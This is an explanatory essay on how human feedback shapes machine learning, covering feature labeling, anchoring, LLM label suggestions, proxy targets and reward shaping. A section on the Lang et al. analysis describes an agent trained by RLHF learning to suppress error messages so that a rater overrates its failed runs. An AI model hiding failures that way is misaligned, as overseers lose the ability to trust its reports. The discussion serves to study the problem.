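Writing a full definition before labelling begins is often too laborious, even for concepts that seem simple, and raters interpret incomplete guidelines differently, according to Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) in *Revolt*. Screening out the inconsistent raters does not solve this, because they are working honestly from inadequate guidelines. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, likewise argue that simple category definitions lack the detail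 that labelling requires. For example, if a definition of "urgent" does not cover boilers, each clerk has to decide for herself whether a message about one is urgent, perhaps halfway through the inbox.

### Words that look relevant but predict little

Besides marking messages, the clerk can tell her filter which words matter. *End-User Feature Labeling* (Wong, Oberst and colleagues, 2011) studied how well people with no training in machine learning do this. The 43 participants, mostly students from outside computer science, read 24 newsgroup posts, six on each of four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. They had twelve minutes to highlight any words, phrases or punctuation they thought would help a computer sort future posts.

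For comparison, a program chose the words with the highest information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about a post's topic from learning whether the post contains the word. A word must be both common and reliable to score highly. Suppose the housing association has 1,000 messages, half of them urgent. If "asbestos" occurs in ten, all urgent, its information gain is only about 0.010 bits. If "since" occurs in 400, of which 260 are urgent, its gain is about 0.044 bits. The clerk would surely name "asbestos" but probably never think of "since".

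The participants' features had an average information gain of 0.035, less than half the program's 0.078. For medicine, the program's first choice was "writes", which no participant chose. The participants' features were closer in meaning to the topics, averaging 0.308 against the program's 0.231 on a scale from −1 to 1 drawn from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations. More closely related features tended to have higher information gain, but relatedness explained only 4 per cent of the variation, so a word's apparent relevance is a poor guide to how much it helps.

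The main kinds of feature differed in the same way:

| Kind of feature | Example | Average number per participant | Information gain | Relatedness to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word already in the model | "sale" | 19.4 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| Phrase | "space shuttle" | 6.0 | 0.048 | 0.394 |
| Separate words in combination | "cold" with "flu" | 4.1 | 0.011 | 0.359 |
| Feature with punctuation | "for sale" with "$" | 2.7 | 0.056 | 0.243 |

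Combinations such as "cold" with "flu" seemed highly relevant but had the lowest information gain, probably because few posts contain both words. Features with punctuation had the lowest relatedness and the highest information gain. The relatedness scores for phrases and combinations are somewhat inflated because the researchers gave each one the score of its most related word.

The program also had an unfair advantage because it calculated information gain from the whole collection, including the posts on which the researchers tested the classifiers. The word it ranked highest for medicine, "writes", may reflect the source rather than the topic, because newsgroup software commonly put a line such as "Smith writes:" above a quotation. A classifier that relied on "writes" might do well on newsgroups and fail on letters to a doctor, where "flu" would still be useful. Users' features can therefore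 look worse than a program's on one collection and yet be less prone to overfitting to the data.

Features can also repeat one another. If a participant highlights "space", "shuttle" and "space shuttle", she has given the computer little more than one piece of evidence. When a post contains features that the user has linked to a topic, Wong and colleagues' algorithm adds up their weights, so a single mention of "space shuttle" would count three times towards the topic of outer space.

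Even so, the participants' features improved the classifiers on average, but by less than the program's did. The size of the benefit also depended on how the algorithm used the features. Wong and colleagues' algorithm compares each new post with the training posts, and treats a training post as more similar if the new post contains words that the user linked to the training post's topic. They tested it against methods from Raghavan and Allan's *An InterActive Algorithm For Asking And Incorporating Feature Feedback*. One multiplies the chosen words by a larger constant than the rest. Another adds an artificial document for each chosen word. Some participants' features made the classifier worse, and the largest losses occurred when these two methods were combined.

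Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) had earlier found in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances* that reweighting features could greatly improve a classifier if an ideal adviser pointed out the most predictive ones. According to Wong and colleagues' summary of this line of work, people took about a fifth as long to label a word as a document, and the benefit was greatest when the training set was small.

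When the training set is small, a user's advice about words is valuable because the data cannot show which of several thousand matter. Suppose a clerk tells a message filter that "leak" means urgent, and the filter treats this tip as equivalent to ten extra urgent messages containing the word. Suppose also that only 60 per cent of messages with "leak" are urgent. After five real messages with the word, three of them urgent, the filter estimates the share at 13/15, or 87 per cent. After 500, 300 of them urgent, it estimates 310/510, or 61 per cent. The poor tip does serious harm at first but almost none later. If the true share were 95 per cent, the tip would be helpful after five messages and unnecessary after 500.

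But scarce training data does not fully explain the difference between the good and bad results, since Wong and colleagues also trained on only 24 posts. The studies also differ in who or what chose the features. An ideal adviser never names a useless word, and Raghavan and colleagues' human participants chose from a list computed in advance, which can exclude words with no predictive value. Wong and colleagues let people highlight anything, and they chose some weak combinations, such as "cold" with "flu", but also useful features that the original model lacked. Including them raised average performance slightly.

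Some methods apply the user's advice to documents that nobody has labelled. Wong and colleagues mention one by Stumpf and colleagues, called user co-training, which uses feature feedback to give these documents provisional labels. This extends the benefit of good advice, but bad advice can mislabel many documents that the user has never read. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) describes DUALIST, a system that asks for labels on both words and documents, so that a user's judgement of whole documents can balance her guesses about words.

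### Outcomes that a rater sees only in part

In the cases so far, the clerk could at least read the whole message, but a rater who judges an agent's work may see only part of what the agent did. Suppose the association uses an agent to install security updates on its office computers, and a rater compares the agent's runs by reading each run's on-screen log.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses RLHF when the rater sees only part of what happened. In its model, the rater infers what happened from what she sees, estimates the value of each run from that inference, and tends to prefer the run with the higher estimate. Training therefore pushes the policy to maximise her estimates instead of the real values.

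For example, suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The rater knows that an error message means failure. When the log contains no error, she thinks the chance of success is 90 per cent, so she values the run at 0.9. One agent succeeds in 60 runs out of 100 and shows an error message whenever it fails. Another succeeds in only 40 out of 100 and suppresses all error messages.

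| Agent | True average value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate | Rater's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 0.60 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Hides errors | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

The rater undervalues every successful run by 0.1 because she cannot be quite certain that it succeeded, and she overvalues every hidden failure by 0.9. As a result, she rates the worse agent far above the better one. If she compares a failed run from each agent, the difference of 0.9 means that she prefers the hidden failure with a probability of about 0.71 under the Bradley-Terry formula, even though both computers are equally unprotected.

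Each row of the table follows the same equation:

rater's average estimate = true average value + overestimate − underestimate

Lang and colleagues' theorem applies when training finds the policy that the rater estimates most highly, but that policy is truly worse than the best one available. The rater must then overestimate the trained policy more than she overestimates the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. This is because the trained policy's estimate is at least as high as the best policy's, while its true value is lower. Its overestimate minus its underestimate, which equals its estimate minus its true value, must therefore be larger than the best policy's.

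Lang and colleagues call the first possibility deceptive inflation, and hiding errors is an example. They call the second overjustification, in which a policy gives up some real value to make its good work more visible. Suppose an agent installs an update successfully but leaves only a short log. The run is worth 1, but the rater is unsure that it worked and values it at 0.9. A second agent also succeeds but spends extra time producing a detailed log that proves it, which reduces the value of the run to 0.95. The rater is certain of this outcome and gives the full 0.95, so she prefers the second run, and training moves the policy towards producing unnecessary proof.

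Both problems can occur even when the rater is careful and unbiased. Her estimate of 90 per cent may have been accurate for the agents she had seen before. It becomes wrong when training produces an agent that hides its failures, because a log without errors is then weaker evidence of success. Other raters with the same screen and expectations would make the same mistake, so averaging their ratings would not remove it.

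Lang and colleagues show that developers who know exactly what the raters can see, and what the raters believe about the rest, can sometimes infer the true values from the comparisons, but that in other cases different sets of true values would produce identical comparisons. The theorem does not show how often either failure occurs in practice, since that depends on what raters can see and which policies training can find.

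A rater without specialist knowledge can be in much the same position even when she reads a complete answer. Suppose the clerk compares two draft replies to a tenant with mould in her bathroom, one telling the tenant to clean it off and the other asking her to book an inspection. The clerk can judge which draft is clearer and more polite, but which advice is better depends on the cause of the mould, which she cannot see and might not recognise if she could. A photograph or a surveyor's report could change her choice if she knows how to read it. Otherwise, the association would need a surveyor to compare the drafts.

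## Users who correct a model while watching its output

The people who highlighted words for Wong and colleagues never saw what the classifier had learned. Users in interactive training normally do, so a clerk can catch mistakes such as a reported gas smell labeled "can wait". But what she sees also influences her answers, and the training procedure usually treats those answers as independent of it.

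### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the clerk's filter, trained on messages from the week of the burst pipe, calculates a probability of 0.89 that the words "Hartley Street" help to predict urgency. The system shows her this figure and prompts her for her own estimate. She has no view about the street, thinks 0.89 sounds reasonable and answers 0.90. If the system treats her answer as independent evidence, its estimate rises to near certainty, even though all the evidence comes from one week's messages, counted once in training and again through her answer. The model overfits to the data rather than to the clerk, who has only repeated an accident of the sample.

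In *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, Daee, Peltola and colleagues call this double use of data and propose a correction. They assume that a user combines the displayed probability with her own knowledge according to Bayes' theorem. The theorem is easiest to apply to odds, which are a probability divided by one minus that probability:

odds of the user's answer = odds shown × likelihood ratio of the user's own knowledge

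The likelihood ratio measures how strongly her own knowledge supports the feature. A ratio of 1 means she has added nothing. The system can calculate the ratio by dividing the odds of her answer by the odds it displayed. For Hartley Street, the odds shown are 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1, and the odds of her answer are 0.90/0.10, or 9, so the ratio is only about 1.1. Without the correction, the system would use 9 as the ratio and multiply 8.1 by 9, which gives odds of about 73 and a probability of about 0.99.

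The two probabilities come from the researchers' own study, in which participants judged how relevant keywords were for predicting the star ratings of kitchen products on Amazon. People who saw the machine's estimate of 0.89 for "best" gave an average answer of 0.90, while people who did not see it gave an average of 0.80. The table applies the formula to three of the keywords, treating each average answer as if one person had given it.

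| Keyword | Probability shown | Average answer | Result without correction | Inferred likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "best" | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| "heavy" | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 2.25 |
| "recommend" | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 15 |

With the correction, the estimate for a keyword considered alone equals the user's answer. Without it, the system exaggerates agreement and can move the estimate the wrong way when the user disagrees. For "heavy", users raised the machine's estimate from 0.20 to 0.36, but the uncorrected system lowers it to 0.12 because it treats any answer below 0.5 as evidence against the word.

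Forty-eight students and researchers took part, but the experimenters excluded three who had skipped most questions or rushed. The remaining 45 judged 70 keywords by moving sliders, which started at the machine's estimates for 22 participants and at zero for the other 23. The prediction model had only 500 training reviews for 824 possible keywords, so the participants' judgments could improve it considerably.

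Without any feedback, the model's mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews was 1.835. Uncorrected answers from people who saw the estimates reduced it to 1.744, and correcting those answers reduced it to 1.705. Answers from people who saw no estimates gave 1.749. User input therefore helped even when the system used the data twice, but the double use reduced the improvement from 0.13 to about 0.09.

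The correction improved predictions for all 22 users. On average, it helped most for the 12 who said they had considered the machine's estimates in some of their answers, as one would expect if it removes repetition. But it also helped the ten who said they had not considered the estimates much, whose answers should have needed little correction. Part of the gain may come from the extra weight the correction gives to disagreements like the one over "recommend".

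The correction may also remove too much. When people saw the model's estimates, the average correlation between their answers and the estimates was 0.46 before the correction and −0.017 after it. Daee and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the method worked. However, the answers of people who didn't see the estimates also correlated with them, at 0.33, presumably because the people and the model had both identified which words matter. A correction that leaves almost no correlation has probably removed some of this genuine agreement.

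The researchers acknowledge that real users do not follow Bayes' theorem exactly and that sliders can cause anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first value one sees. A slider that starts at zero may pull answers down, which could have affected both groups.

### Edits that chase a score

Each participant in that study answered once, but many interactive systems retrain after every answer and display a new score, so the user can make whatever change raises it. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied this kind of system in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They expected that users who trusted their own knowledge too much could put their biases into the model, while those who trusted the display too much could fit the model to chance patterns in the data behind it.

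Their first experiment tested which of the two influences is stronger. One hundred crowdworkers judged whether each of 56 words would help a computer tell positive film reviews from negative ones. For each word, they saw ten short extracts from reviews and two scores, one for a model that used the word and one for a model that didn't. The workers believed the scores came from a real model, but the researchers had invented them so that they could make the two influences conflict. For example, they gave "amazing" a score of 52 if the model used it and 94 if it didn't.

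Both the scores and the workers' prior beliefs influenced their decisions, but prior beliefs had more influence. In a statistical model of those decisions, a word's emotional strength, as listed in a dictionary, had a coefficient of 3.46, compared with 1.06 for the difference in scores. The scores influenced decisions most when the words were neutral and the workers had little prior belief about them. Workers also took longer when the score contradicted the word's apparent meaning, so they seem to have noticed the conflict.

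The second experiment used a real model and 25 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each person's model was trained on 400 reviews and used about 6,460 features (words and short phrases). The system showed the participant the 56 features with the highest information gain, one at a time, along with the model's score with and without each feature on a development set of 100 reviews. If the participant called a feature irrelevant, the system removed it and retrained the model. A test set of 2,500 reviews stayed hidden until the end.

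The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most members of a category and includes few non-members. After the participants changed their models, average F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set, which contained the reviews used to compute the displayed score, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set.

Suppose that removing a word has no real effect but randomly raises or lowers the development score by one point. A user who accepts only the removals that raise the score gains an average of half a point per word tried. After eight words, the score has risen by about four points, but the model is no better on new reviews. In the experiment, the displayed differences averaged between four and five points for a single feature out of thousands. With only 100 reviews, much of that was probably chance.

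The participants did not follow the scores closely. They removed 28.3 features on average, but the scores supported removing only 14.2 of these. Overall, about 30 of 56 decisions to keep or remove a feature matched the scores. Participants rated the importance of the scores at 1.96 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for their own knowledge of the words. Even this loose attention to the scores was associated with a clear gain on the development set.

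Whether the edits did harm is less certain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the edits had no significant effect on test F1, reporting a 95 per cent confidence interval for the change that includes zero and a rank test p-value of 0.230. But they also report a mean change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019. For 25 people, those figures would normally give an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero, so one of the published numbers may be wrong. Either way, the development score was misleading, since it rose while the test score did not.

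Some users did improve their models on the test set, but the researchers could not find anything that distinguished them from the others. Even in the successful cases that the researchers plotted, test F1 went up and down over the 56 decisions instead of rising steadily.

### What the simulations add

Wu and colleagues then wrote programs to simulate users editing features. One simulated user relied only on the emotional strength of words, a second only on the development score, and a third weighed the two as the practitioners had. They edited by deleting features, by replacing single words with phrases that contained them, or by repairing the worst misclassified documents one at a time. The researchers also varied the dataset, its size, the learning algorithm and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. They repeated each combination 100 times, for a total of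 97,200 runs. A run ended only after the simulated user had rejected 1,000 changes in a row, so fatigue cannot explain a poor result.

| Simulated condition | Average change in test F1 |
|---|---|
| Each of the three decision rules | Not significant |
| Each of the three ways of editing | Not significant |
| Film reviews | Small gain |
| Tweets, and emails sorted for spam | Loss |
| 500 labelled items | Gain |
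| 1,000 labelled items | Not significant |
| 5,000 labelled items | Loss |
| Logistic regression | Loss |
| Random forest and support vector machine | Not significant |
| Strongest regularisation | Gain, but the final model was poor |

The researchers had expected the mixed rule to do less harm than the two extremes, and single-document repairs to do the most harm, but neither expectation held. The clearest pattern was that edits tended to help when labelled items were scarce and to hurt when they were plentiful. In a pilot with only five training items, the edits helped again, but the models were still hardly better than guessing.

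The simulated users' gain with 500 items does not match the human experiment, in which the practitioners' average test score fell. Wu and colleagues split the items the same way in both experiments, with 400 for training and 100 for development. The simulated users may have been too unlike people. The change also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.019 for 500 items, so a single run could easily raise or lower F1 by two points.

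Wu and colleagues limit their claim to feature selection in simple text classification, and they state that they do not conclude that interactive machine learning fails. They note that participants might have paid more attention to the scores if the task had been their own. The dictionary used to measure emotional strength also ignores context, so it counts "Oscar" as neutral even though the word is often praise in a film review. Participants also saw no explanation of the model's decisions. Wu and colleagues point out that Kulesza and colleagues did provide explanations and found that F1 generally improved as users gave more feedback.

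### Why the two studies disagree about user input

Advice about features helped in one study and not in the other. What the users could do with their knowledge explains this better than scarce data does, because both models had more features than training reviews, with 824 features for 500 reviews in Daee and colleagues' study and about 6,460 for 400 in the practitioners' experiment.

The practitioners could only remove features or leave them alone, and the candidates for removal were the features that ranked as most informative on the training data. If a practitioner knew that "awful" signals a bad review and marked it relevant, nothing changed, because the model was already using the word. Participants in the keyword study could also tell the model about a word that was undervalued in training. When they raised "recommend" from 0.16 to 0.74, they added knowledge that the model had not learned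 from the 500 reviews.

Mistakes also had different consequences. When a practitioner wrongly removed a feature, the model lost it completely, however strongly the data supported it. In the keyword study, the system combined a graded answer with the training data, so a mildly wrong answer did limited damage. Wu and colleagues suggest that systems should treat a user's decisions as uncertain evidence, not as commands.

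Another difference is that participants in the keyword study answered once and saw no development score, while the practitioners responded to 56 scores based on the same 100 reviews. Daee and colleagues warn that a validation set becomes another training set once users adjust the model in response to it.

Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. Together, though, the studies suggest that the association should ask the clerk how strongly words such as "asbestos" bear on urgency, especially words that appear in few messages, and combine her answers with the data. It should not let her delete words one by one while she watches a score.

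### Explanations that help some users and mislead others

When a system shows a user its prediction and asks whether it is correct, anchoring can affect the labels. If the clerk is unsure about a message and accepts the filter's guess, the guess enters the training data as her judgement, and the next model learns it as ground truth.

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations protect against this. They asked crowdworkers to judge from census profiles whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and analysed the results of 36 of them, 12 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the profile, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw both along with a bar chart of the five features, such as occupation, that contributed most to the prediction. Every participant first practised on 20 cases with the answers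 revealed, and the researchers used these scores to measure knowledge of the task. Each then labelled 20 cases for a model early in training and 20 for a model late in training.

Compared with predictions alone, explanations improved the labels of people who had done well in practice and worsened those of people who had done badly. The researchers had expected explanations to be especially useful to people with little knowledge of the task, but these participants became more likely to agree with wrong predictions. A plausible reason is that it takes knowledge of the subject to spot a bad argument, so people without it find a prediction more convincing when any reason is given. With only 12 people per group and p-values of 0.03 and 0.05, these results need repeating.

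Ghai and colleagues found no significant effect on the accuracy of the trained models. This is weak evidence that anchoring is harmless, since each person supplied only 20 labels to each model. The late-stage models had already learned from 200 correct labels, and 20 more changed their average accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points in any group, so even very bad labels might have made little difference.

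Active learning may increase the danger, because the cases it selects are often hard for people too. On average, the participants correctly labelled 62 to 67 per cent of the early cases but only 54 to 59 per cent of the late ones. As the clerk's filter improves, it will likewise more often show her messages that she finds hard to judge, and she may then accept its suggestions more readily.

Displays also have benefits. People who saw explanations trusted the early models less and the late ones more, so they could better judge when a model was ready. Ghai and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Rosenthal and Dey, in which people labelled more accurately when the system showed them its prediction and some context, such as keywords. Seeing a prediction improves a label when the prediction is right and the user would otherwise have been wrong, but users who cannot tell right predictions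 from wrong ones will accept both.

### Suggested labels and the tests built from them

Label suggestions from large language models can have a much larger effect. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators, who worked mostly on 200 extracts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Annotators could give each extract any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people judged each extract, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or as highlighted options.

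Only 40 per cent of GPT-4's labels matched the majority decision of the unaided annotators. Among annotators who had seen GPT-4's labels, the figure was 81 to 87 per cent, depending on how the interface presented the labels. The unaided annotators applied one label for a motive, "basing decisions on data", to four extracts, while those who saw GPT-4's labels as text applied it to 19. A researcher who used the assisted labels would conclude that data mattered far more to these New Yorkers than the unaided labels suggest.

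Majority voting normally protects against individual errors, but it can amplify the influence of a suggestion that every voter sees. Suppose five people, working alone, would each choose a certain label with a probability of 0.3. At least three of them will choose it about 16 per cent of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's probability to 0.7, the majority will choose the label about 84 per cent of the time. Because all five see the same suggestion, it biases them in the same direction and makes them agree more with one another.

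The suggestions also made the model appear more accurate. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when measured against the majority labels of unaided people, and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model and the extracts were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from the labels. The F1 of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, also rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen its own suggestions.

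These results do not prove that the assisted labels were worse. The task was subjective, and unaided annotators showed only low to moderate agreement with each other, so GPT-4 may sometimes have suggested a theme that people had missed. Annotators also did not fail simple comprehension checks significantly more often with assistance. But a score of 0.79 cannot show whether the assisted labels were worse, because it partly measures how persuasive the suggestions were.

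The suggestions also didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per extract without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. Schroeder and colleagues caution that experts, or people who know the community, might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

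GPT-4 did not learn from the annotators in this experiment. In interactive training, the model would train on the assisted labels and so learn from its own earlier suggestions, which a majority of people would appear to have approved. The study of German Covid-19 posts left open whether suggestions amplify bias in this way. Schroeder and colleagues' results suggest that the first step, people shifting their labels towards the model's, is likely for subjective tasks.

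### Choosing what the model should predict

A displayed score can also affect how the task is defined. The housing association may want to predict urgency but have no record of it in its old messages. It would then need a proxy target, something measurable that stands in for urgency, such as whether a repair team visited within 24 hours or whether the tenant wrote again the next day. The second might be easier to predict from the wording of a message, but it could measure impatience more than urgency.

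Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, studied the choice of a proxy for a model to predict, with 20 participants who had some training in machine learning. Using a survey of students during the pandemic, each participant built one proxy for harm to academic performance and one for harm to social and emotional life. Each proxy set thresholds for several survey answers and classified a student as harmed if enough of those answers met their thresholds. A model then predicted that classification from other survey answers.

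Participants used a different interface for each proxy. With the relevance-first interface, they chose a survey question for its meaning and then saw how well the model could predict the resulting proxy. With the performance-first interface, the system tried many small changes to the proxy and listed those with the highest F1, and participants decided which were relevant.

| Measure | Relevance first | Performance first |
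|---|---|---|
| F1 of the model | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| Share of relevant groups of questions covered | 0.574 | 0.448 |
| Share of chosen questions that were relevant | 0.841 | 0.743 |
| Ease of reaching a satisfying proxy, out of 7 | 4.2 | 5.3 |

Models built with the performance-first interface predicted their targets better, but those targets covered fewer aspects of the harm that participants were supposed to capture. The differences in F1, coverage and ease were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of relevant questions was not, although that share and two other measures of relevance differed in the same direction.

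Relevance was judged against the participants' own ratings of the questions before each task. As a group, they therefore moved away from what they had considered relevant, yet found it easier to reach a proxy that satisfied them. They did not report giving performance significantly more importance. Guo and colleagues suggest that numbers are easier to compare than judgements about meaning. With both interfaces, participants tended to pick candidates near the top of the F1 range they had looked at, but the performance-first list showed them more high-scoring candidates.

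An ordinary test set cannot reveal this problem because it measures how well a model predicts the proxy. A model that accurately predicts impatience will pass even if the association wanted to predict urgency. The experiment was small and gave people at most 15 minutes per task, and a team with separate domain experts might have preserved relevance better. One advantage of the fast feedback was that participants made about ten revisions per session, which Guo and colleagues estimate could take a team months in current practice.

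### Cases that disappear from view

When a model's output determines which cases the user sees, she may not see some of the cases it gets wrong. Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020) examine this situation in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* and call the result iterated algorithmic bias. The model selects some items, the user labels some of those, and the model retrains on the labels before making the next selection.

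Their framework comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the speech of the last. Earlier work had shown mathematically that a chain of ideal Bayesian learners ends up with the assumptions it started with, as long as one learner's conclusions do not affect which examples the next one receives. This condition fails in a recommender system or a message filter because the current model chooses the examples for the next round, so its errors can affect the data that might have corrected them.

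Sun and colleagues simulated three ways of choosing items: at random, by active learning, and with a filter that shows the items it predicts the person will find relevant. They also varied whether the simulated person labelled the items she saw. All of these choices affected what the model learned. The researchers then measured the model's blind spot, the relevant items to which it gave a probability of relevance below 0.5 and which a filter would therefore probably hide. The blind spot contained 4 per cent of relevant items in one simulation with the filter and 75 per cent in another that used real ratings. These figures differ too much for either to be a good guide to how another system would behave, and no people took part in the interaction itself.

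If the association showed the clerk only the messages marked "urgent", she would still notice and correct false alarms, but she would never see an urgent message that the filter had put under "can wait". Her corrections would all push the filter to mark fewer messages as urgent, so it could become stricter with every round, even if she never gave a wrong label. The filter would miss the carbon monoxide alarms again, and she would have no chance to label one.

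Showing her some hidden messages at random would break the cycle, but slowly for rare kinds of message. Suppose the filter hides 400 messages a week, two of which are about alarms. If she checks 20 of them at random each week, she will find one alarm message every ten weeks on average.

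## Agents trained by praise, correction and demonstration

The clerk's filter makes one decision per message, and she can mark each decision right or wrong. An agent that acts over time makes a series of decisions, many of which matter only for what they lead to. Suppose the housing association buys a small robot to carry tools from the storeroom to the repair workshop and asks the clerk to train it. She watches it move and presses one key for praise and another for blame. The learning algorithm must infer which action each key press refers to and what she meant by it. If its assumptions about her feedback are wrong, the robot can learn something she never wanted, even though she knows the task perfectly.

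### Predicting the trainer's reward

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, an algorithm that builds a model of the trainer's rewards and acts on its predictions. It repeats four steps:

1. For each action open to the agent, the model predicts how much reward the trainer would give.
2. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction.
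3. If the trainer responds, the algorithm subtracts the prediction from the reward she gave.
4. It adjusts the model to make that difference smaller.

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 0.3 for turning left and the clerk gives a reward of 1. An algorithm that corrects a fifth of the 0.7 difference each time raises the prediction to 0.44. If she presses nothing, TAMER does not update the model, because she may have looked away.

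People also take time to react. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, Mountain Car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb one. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions. The researchers therefore assumed that a key press referred to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

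A TAMER agent chooses the action it expects its trainer to reward most now, without adding up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when she judges it. Agents learn quickly this way. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. One algorithm that learned without a trainer needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, although others cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

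These agents learn quickly, but their performance depends on who trains them. In one task, Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents. Those taught by the five best trainers consistently beat the automatic learners, while those taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than an automatic learner tuned for the full 20 attempts. Technical training did not explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

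Gaps in a trainer's knowledge can also limit what the agent tries. A TAMER agent keeps choosing the same action until blame lowers its prediction for that action below its prediction for another. Knox and Stone note that this does not produce enough exploration when the trainer is unaware of some actions or does not know their value. If the clerk praises the robot for leaving the storeroom by the front door, it may never try a more convenient back door she has forgotten.

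### What people use rewards to say

TAMER treats a reward as a judgement of something the agent has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) studied whether people use rewards this way. Eighteen participants taught Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. They could send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to attach the reward to it. The instructions described the rewards as feedback.

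Fifteen of the 18 people nevertheless rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf. An empty bowl on the shelf is not a step towards a cake, so the researchers concluded that these people were telling Sophie what to use next. Her learning algorithm could not treat the reward as guidance and credited it to what had already happened. If Sophie had just put the bowl down, for example, praise that meant "pick it up" would have encouraged her to put it down again.

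The participants also gave more praise than blame: on average, 69.8 per cent of their messages were positive. Sophie's progress does not explain this, because 16 of the 18 participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) takes these first-quarter figures from Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article. Some participants believed that Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on blame because the agent did not react to it immediately.

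People changed how they gave feedback as they learned how Sophie worked. They gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they had realised that their feedback was helping even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many had also tried attaching rewards to objects but stopped when it seemed to make no difference. They were right, because the algorithm ignored the object.

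All but one of the participants taught the task successfully, so these habits do not always prevent learning, but they can waste information that a better design would use. In a follow-up study, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to accept guidance about its next action and reported significant improvements on several measures of learning. The MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, also recommends that an agent show its intentions, for instance by looking at the object it is about to use. A trainer can then correct an action before it happens.

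### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Extra praise does little harm to a TAMER agent, because the best action only needs a higher predicted reward than the alternatives, but it can ruin the training of an agent trained to maximise its total reward over time.

Such an agent usually applies a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for 0.9 of its value, and a reward two steps ahead for 0.81. Suppose the clerk gives the tool-carrying robot an average of +0.2 per step on the ten-step route to the workshop, where the task ends. She also gives it +0.1 per step when it circles the storeroom, because it is at least moving smoothly. The totals, counted from the start, depend heavily on the discount factor:

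| Discount factor | Circling for ever | Reaching the workshop | Better for total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Workshop |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Workshop |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.30 | Workshop |
| 0.99 | 10.00 | 1.91 | Circling |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.00 | Circling |

The robot's preference reverses at a discount factor of about 0.93. Above that, it avoids the workshop because arriving there ends the praise, even though the clerk praised the correct route twice as generously. To make the workshop worth more at a factor of 0.99, she would have to add a bonus of about 8.9 on arrival, roughly 44 times her usual reward for a correct step.

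Knox and Stone call a loop with a positive total reward a positive circuit. They had named the problem in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and their 2014 article tests how often it occurs. They examined records of 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more positive than negative reward even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

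In one experiment, researchers trained new agents to maximise the rewards predicted by models of the feedback that 19 people had given in Mountain Car, using different discount factors. With a factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and with 0.99, 18 did. As the discount factor rose, the agents collected more of the predicted reward but got worse at the task. All five agents inspected at a factor of 1 were going round in circles.

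Those trainers had taught short-sighted agents, and might have given different rewards to far-sighted ones. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people trained a simulated robot to find water in a 30-square maze. Each trainer's robot kept the same discount factor throughout. Robots with higher discount factors were again less successful. Of the trainers' 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

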